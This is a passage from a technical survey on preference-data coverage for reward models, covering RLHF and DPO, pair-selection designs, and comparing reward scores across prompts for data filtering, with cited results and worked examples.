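A second definition of coverage, which doesn't need a linear score, comes from *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024). It uses the largest ratio between the policy's probability of giving an answer and that answer's probability in the labelled data. If an answer appears 0.1% of the time in the data and the policy gives it 50% of the time, the ratio for that answer is 500. The reward model's average squared error on the policy's answers can be as much as the largest ratio times its average squared error on the data.

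This definition assumes that the labelled prompts have the same mix as the prompts in use. If they don't, the two mismatches multiply. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 10% of use but only 1% of the labels. Errors on it then count ten times as much in use as in the data, which turns a ratio of 500 into 5,000. A diversity rule that raises its share of the labels to 10% removes the factor of ten, but the factor of 500 remains.

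Best-of-N selection, the usual test, is a mild version of this target. It can make an answer at most N times as likely, so the best-of-500 results for weighted D-optimal design involve a ratio of at most 500. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio over the policy's own answers, but this average can be small even when the ratio for one answer is very large. A policy that raises the probability of one answer from 0.001% to 10%, and lowers all the others in proportion, has a KL divergence of only about 0.8, while the ratio for that answer is 10,000.

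The penalty still narrows the range of policies the reward model must generalize to. Song and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a reward model only needs data that covers policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), by contrast, needs data that covers every policy it could produce. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that developers can skip the cautious step that Zhu and colleagues used, which takes a lot of computation, but its guarantee still depends on how well the data covers the relevant policies.

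Collecting labels in rounds can improve coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study DPO in which judges compare the latest model's own answers in each round. If the batches are large enough, each round brings the model closer to the best policy, so the next batch covers that policy better. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy this way takes a number of labels proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ when all the answers come from the starting model. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, that is 2.3 versus 100. The theorem assumes a linear model and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

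Online training can also make coverage worse. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a collapse in which the policy loses the starting model's coverage of high-reward answers. Fresh labels on the policy's own answers would then give the reward model little information about the good answers the policy has stopped giving.

Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler based on G-optimal design that developers can compute before training. It reaches the best policy in two rounds, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the starting model's coverage. The sampler suits a developer who can't predict how the policy will change, since a design that covers every direction also covers the one the policy moves in. But someone still has to produce the answers the design includes, even those the starting model would almost never write.

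### Choosing pairs for the final policy

A developer who has some idea of where the policy will go can spend labels more selectively. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose comparisons to improve the final policy and not the accuracy of the estimated scores. For policies trained with DPO, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy is, up to constants and with enough labels, both at most and at least

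$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\big)$$

For a linear model, $\Sigma$ is again the average of $zz^\top$, up to a constant. The matrix $I$ describes how much the best policy's answers to the same prompt vary along each direction. An error in a weight does more damage along directions where the answers vary more, because it changes more of the policy's choices.

Suppose each comparison informs only one of two directions, and the policy's answers have a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second. If a share $q$ of the labels goes to the first direction, the trace is $9/q+1/(1-q)$. D-optimal design does not depend on the variances and splits the labels evenly, which gives a trace of 20. The trace is lowest, at 16, when three quarters of the labels go to the first direction, so D-optimal design needs 25% more labels to reach the same trace.

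The best policy is unknown before training, so Han and colleagues compute $I$ from the starting model. Their guarantee weakens as the best policy moves away from it, which is also when good coverage is hardest to get. The theorem makes several other assumptions:

- Verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, and some setting of the weights gives the best policy.
- The candidate answers to each prompt differ along every direction that comparisons can reveal.
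- The chosen comparisons leave none of those directions out.

The last two are conditions on diversity, so the method works within a varied set of answers and doesn't remove the need for one.

In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, the design did almost as well as it would have with the true weights, and it beat choosing pairs uniformly. Han and colleagues then trained GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. In one test, repeated 30 times, they generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and labelled 175 of the pairs. In another, repeated 80 times, they kept 175 prompts and chose one pair from eight answers to each. In both tests, the design gave higher rewards for the same KL divergence. This is some evidence that choosing prompts and choosing answers can each help when the labelling budget is small enough for selection to matter.

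The largest test used 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. With 50% or 60% of the comparisons, the design produced answers that GPT-4.1 preferred more often than those from the baseline. This result is harder to interpret because the baseline took the first comparisons in the pool rather than a random sample, so if the data are grouped by source, part of the gain could come from a better mix of sources. The starting model had also trained on the preferred answers from the whole training set, which a developer wouldn't have before buying labels.

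None of these tests included k-center, a determinantal point process or D-optimal design, so they don't show that aiming at the final policy works better than aiming for diversity. They also all used DPO, and nobody has tested the criterion by training a separate reward model.

### Scores compared between prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data. They score answers to many prompts and keep, say, the top 30%. This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, but comparisons between two answers to the same prompt don't determine how answers to different prompts should score relative to each other.

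Suppose people would rate the answers to one prompt 4 and 3, and the answers to another prompt 2 and 1. A reward model that scores the first pair 0.5 and 0 and the second pair 3 and 2 ranks the answers to each prompt correctly. But if the developer keeps the two highest-scoring answers across both prompts, they will keep the two that people would rate lowest.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much this matters by training reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on groups of four answers that people had rated from 0 to 4. One version learned both the differences within each group and the group's average rating, while another learned only the differences. At the larger size, the version that learned only the differences ranked pairs within a prompt slightly better (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it kept were rated 0.12 points lower on average.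 The smaller models showed the same pattern.

A second experiment used six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This doesn't change the ranking of answers within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Without the subtraction, the selected answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

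The largest drop was for a Skywork model trained on pairs, so its scores contained useful information about which prompts had good answers, although the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require this. The information may come from the pretrained language model. Because of it, comparisons across prompts that are labelled by an existing reward model, like those of Shen and colleagues, seem less arbitrary than they would if we considered only the loss function.

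The problem affects filtering much more than reinforcement learning, where adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. The practical benefit is uncertain even for filtering, since a preliminary test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between language models fine-tuned on the two kinds of selection. A developer who needs scores that are comparable between prompts would have to collect some ratings of single answers, or some comparisons between answers to different prompts. Choosing more varied prompts for ordinary comparisons would not make the scores comparable.
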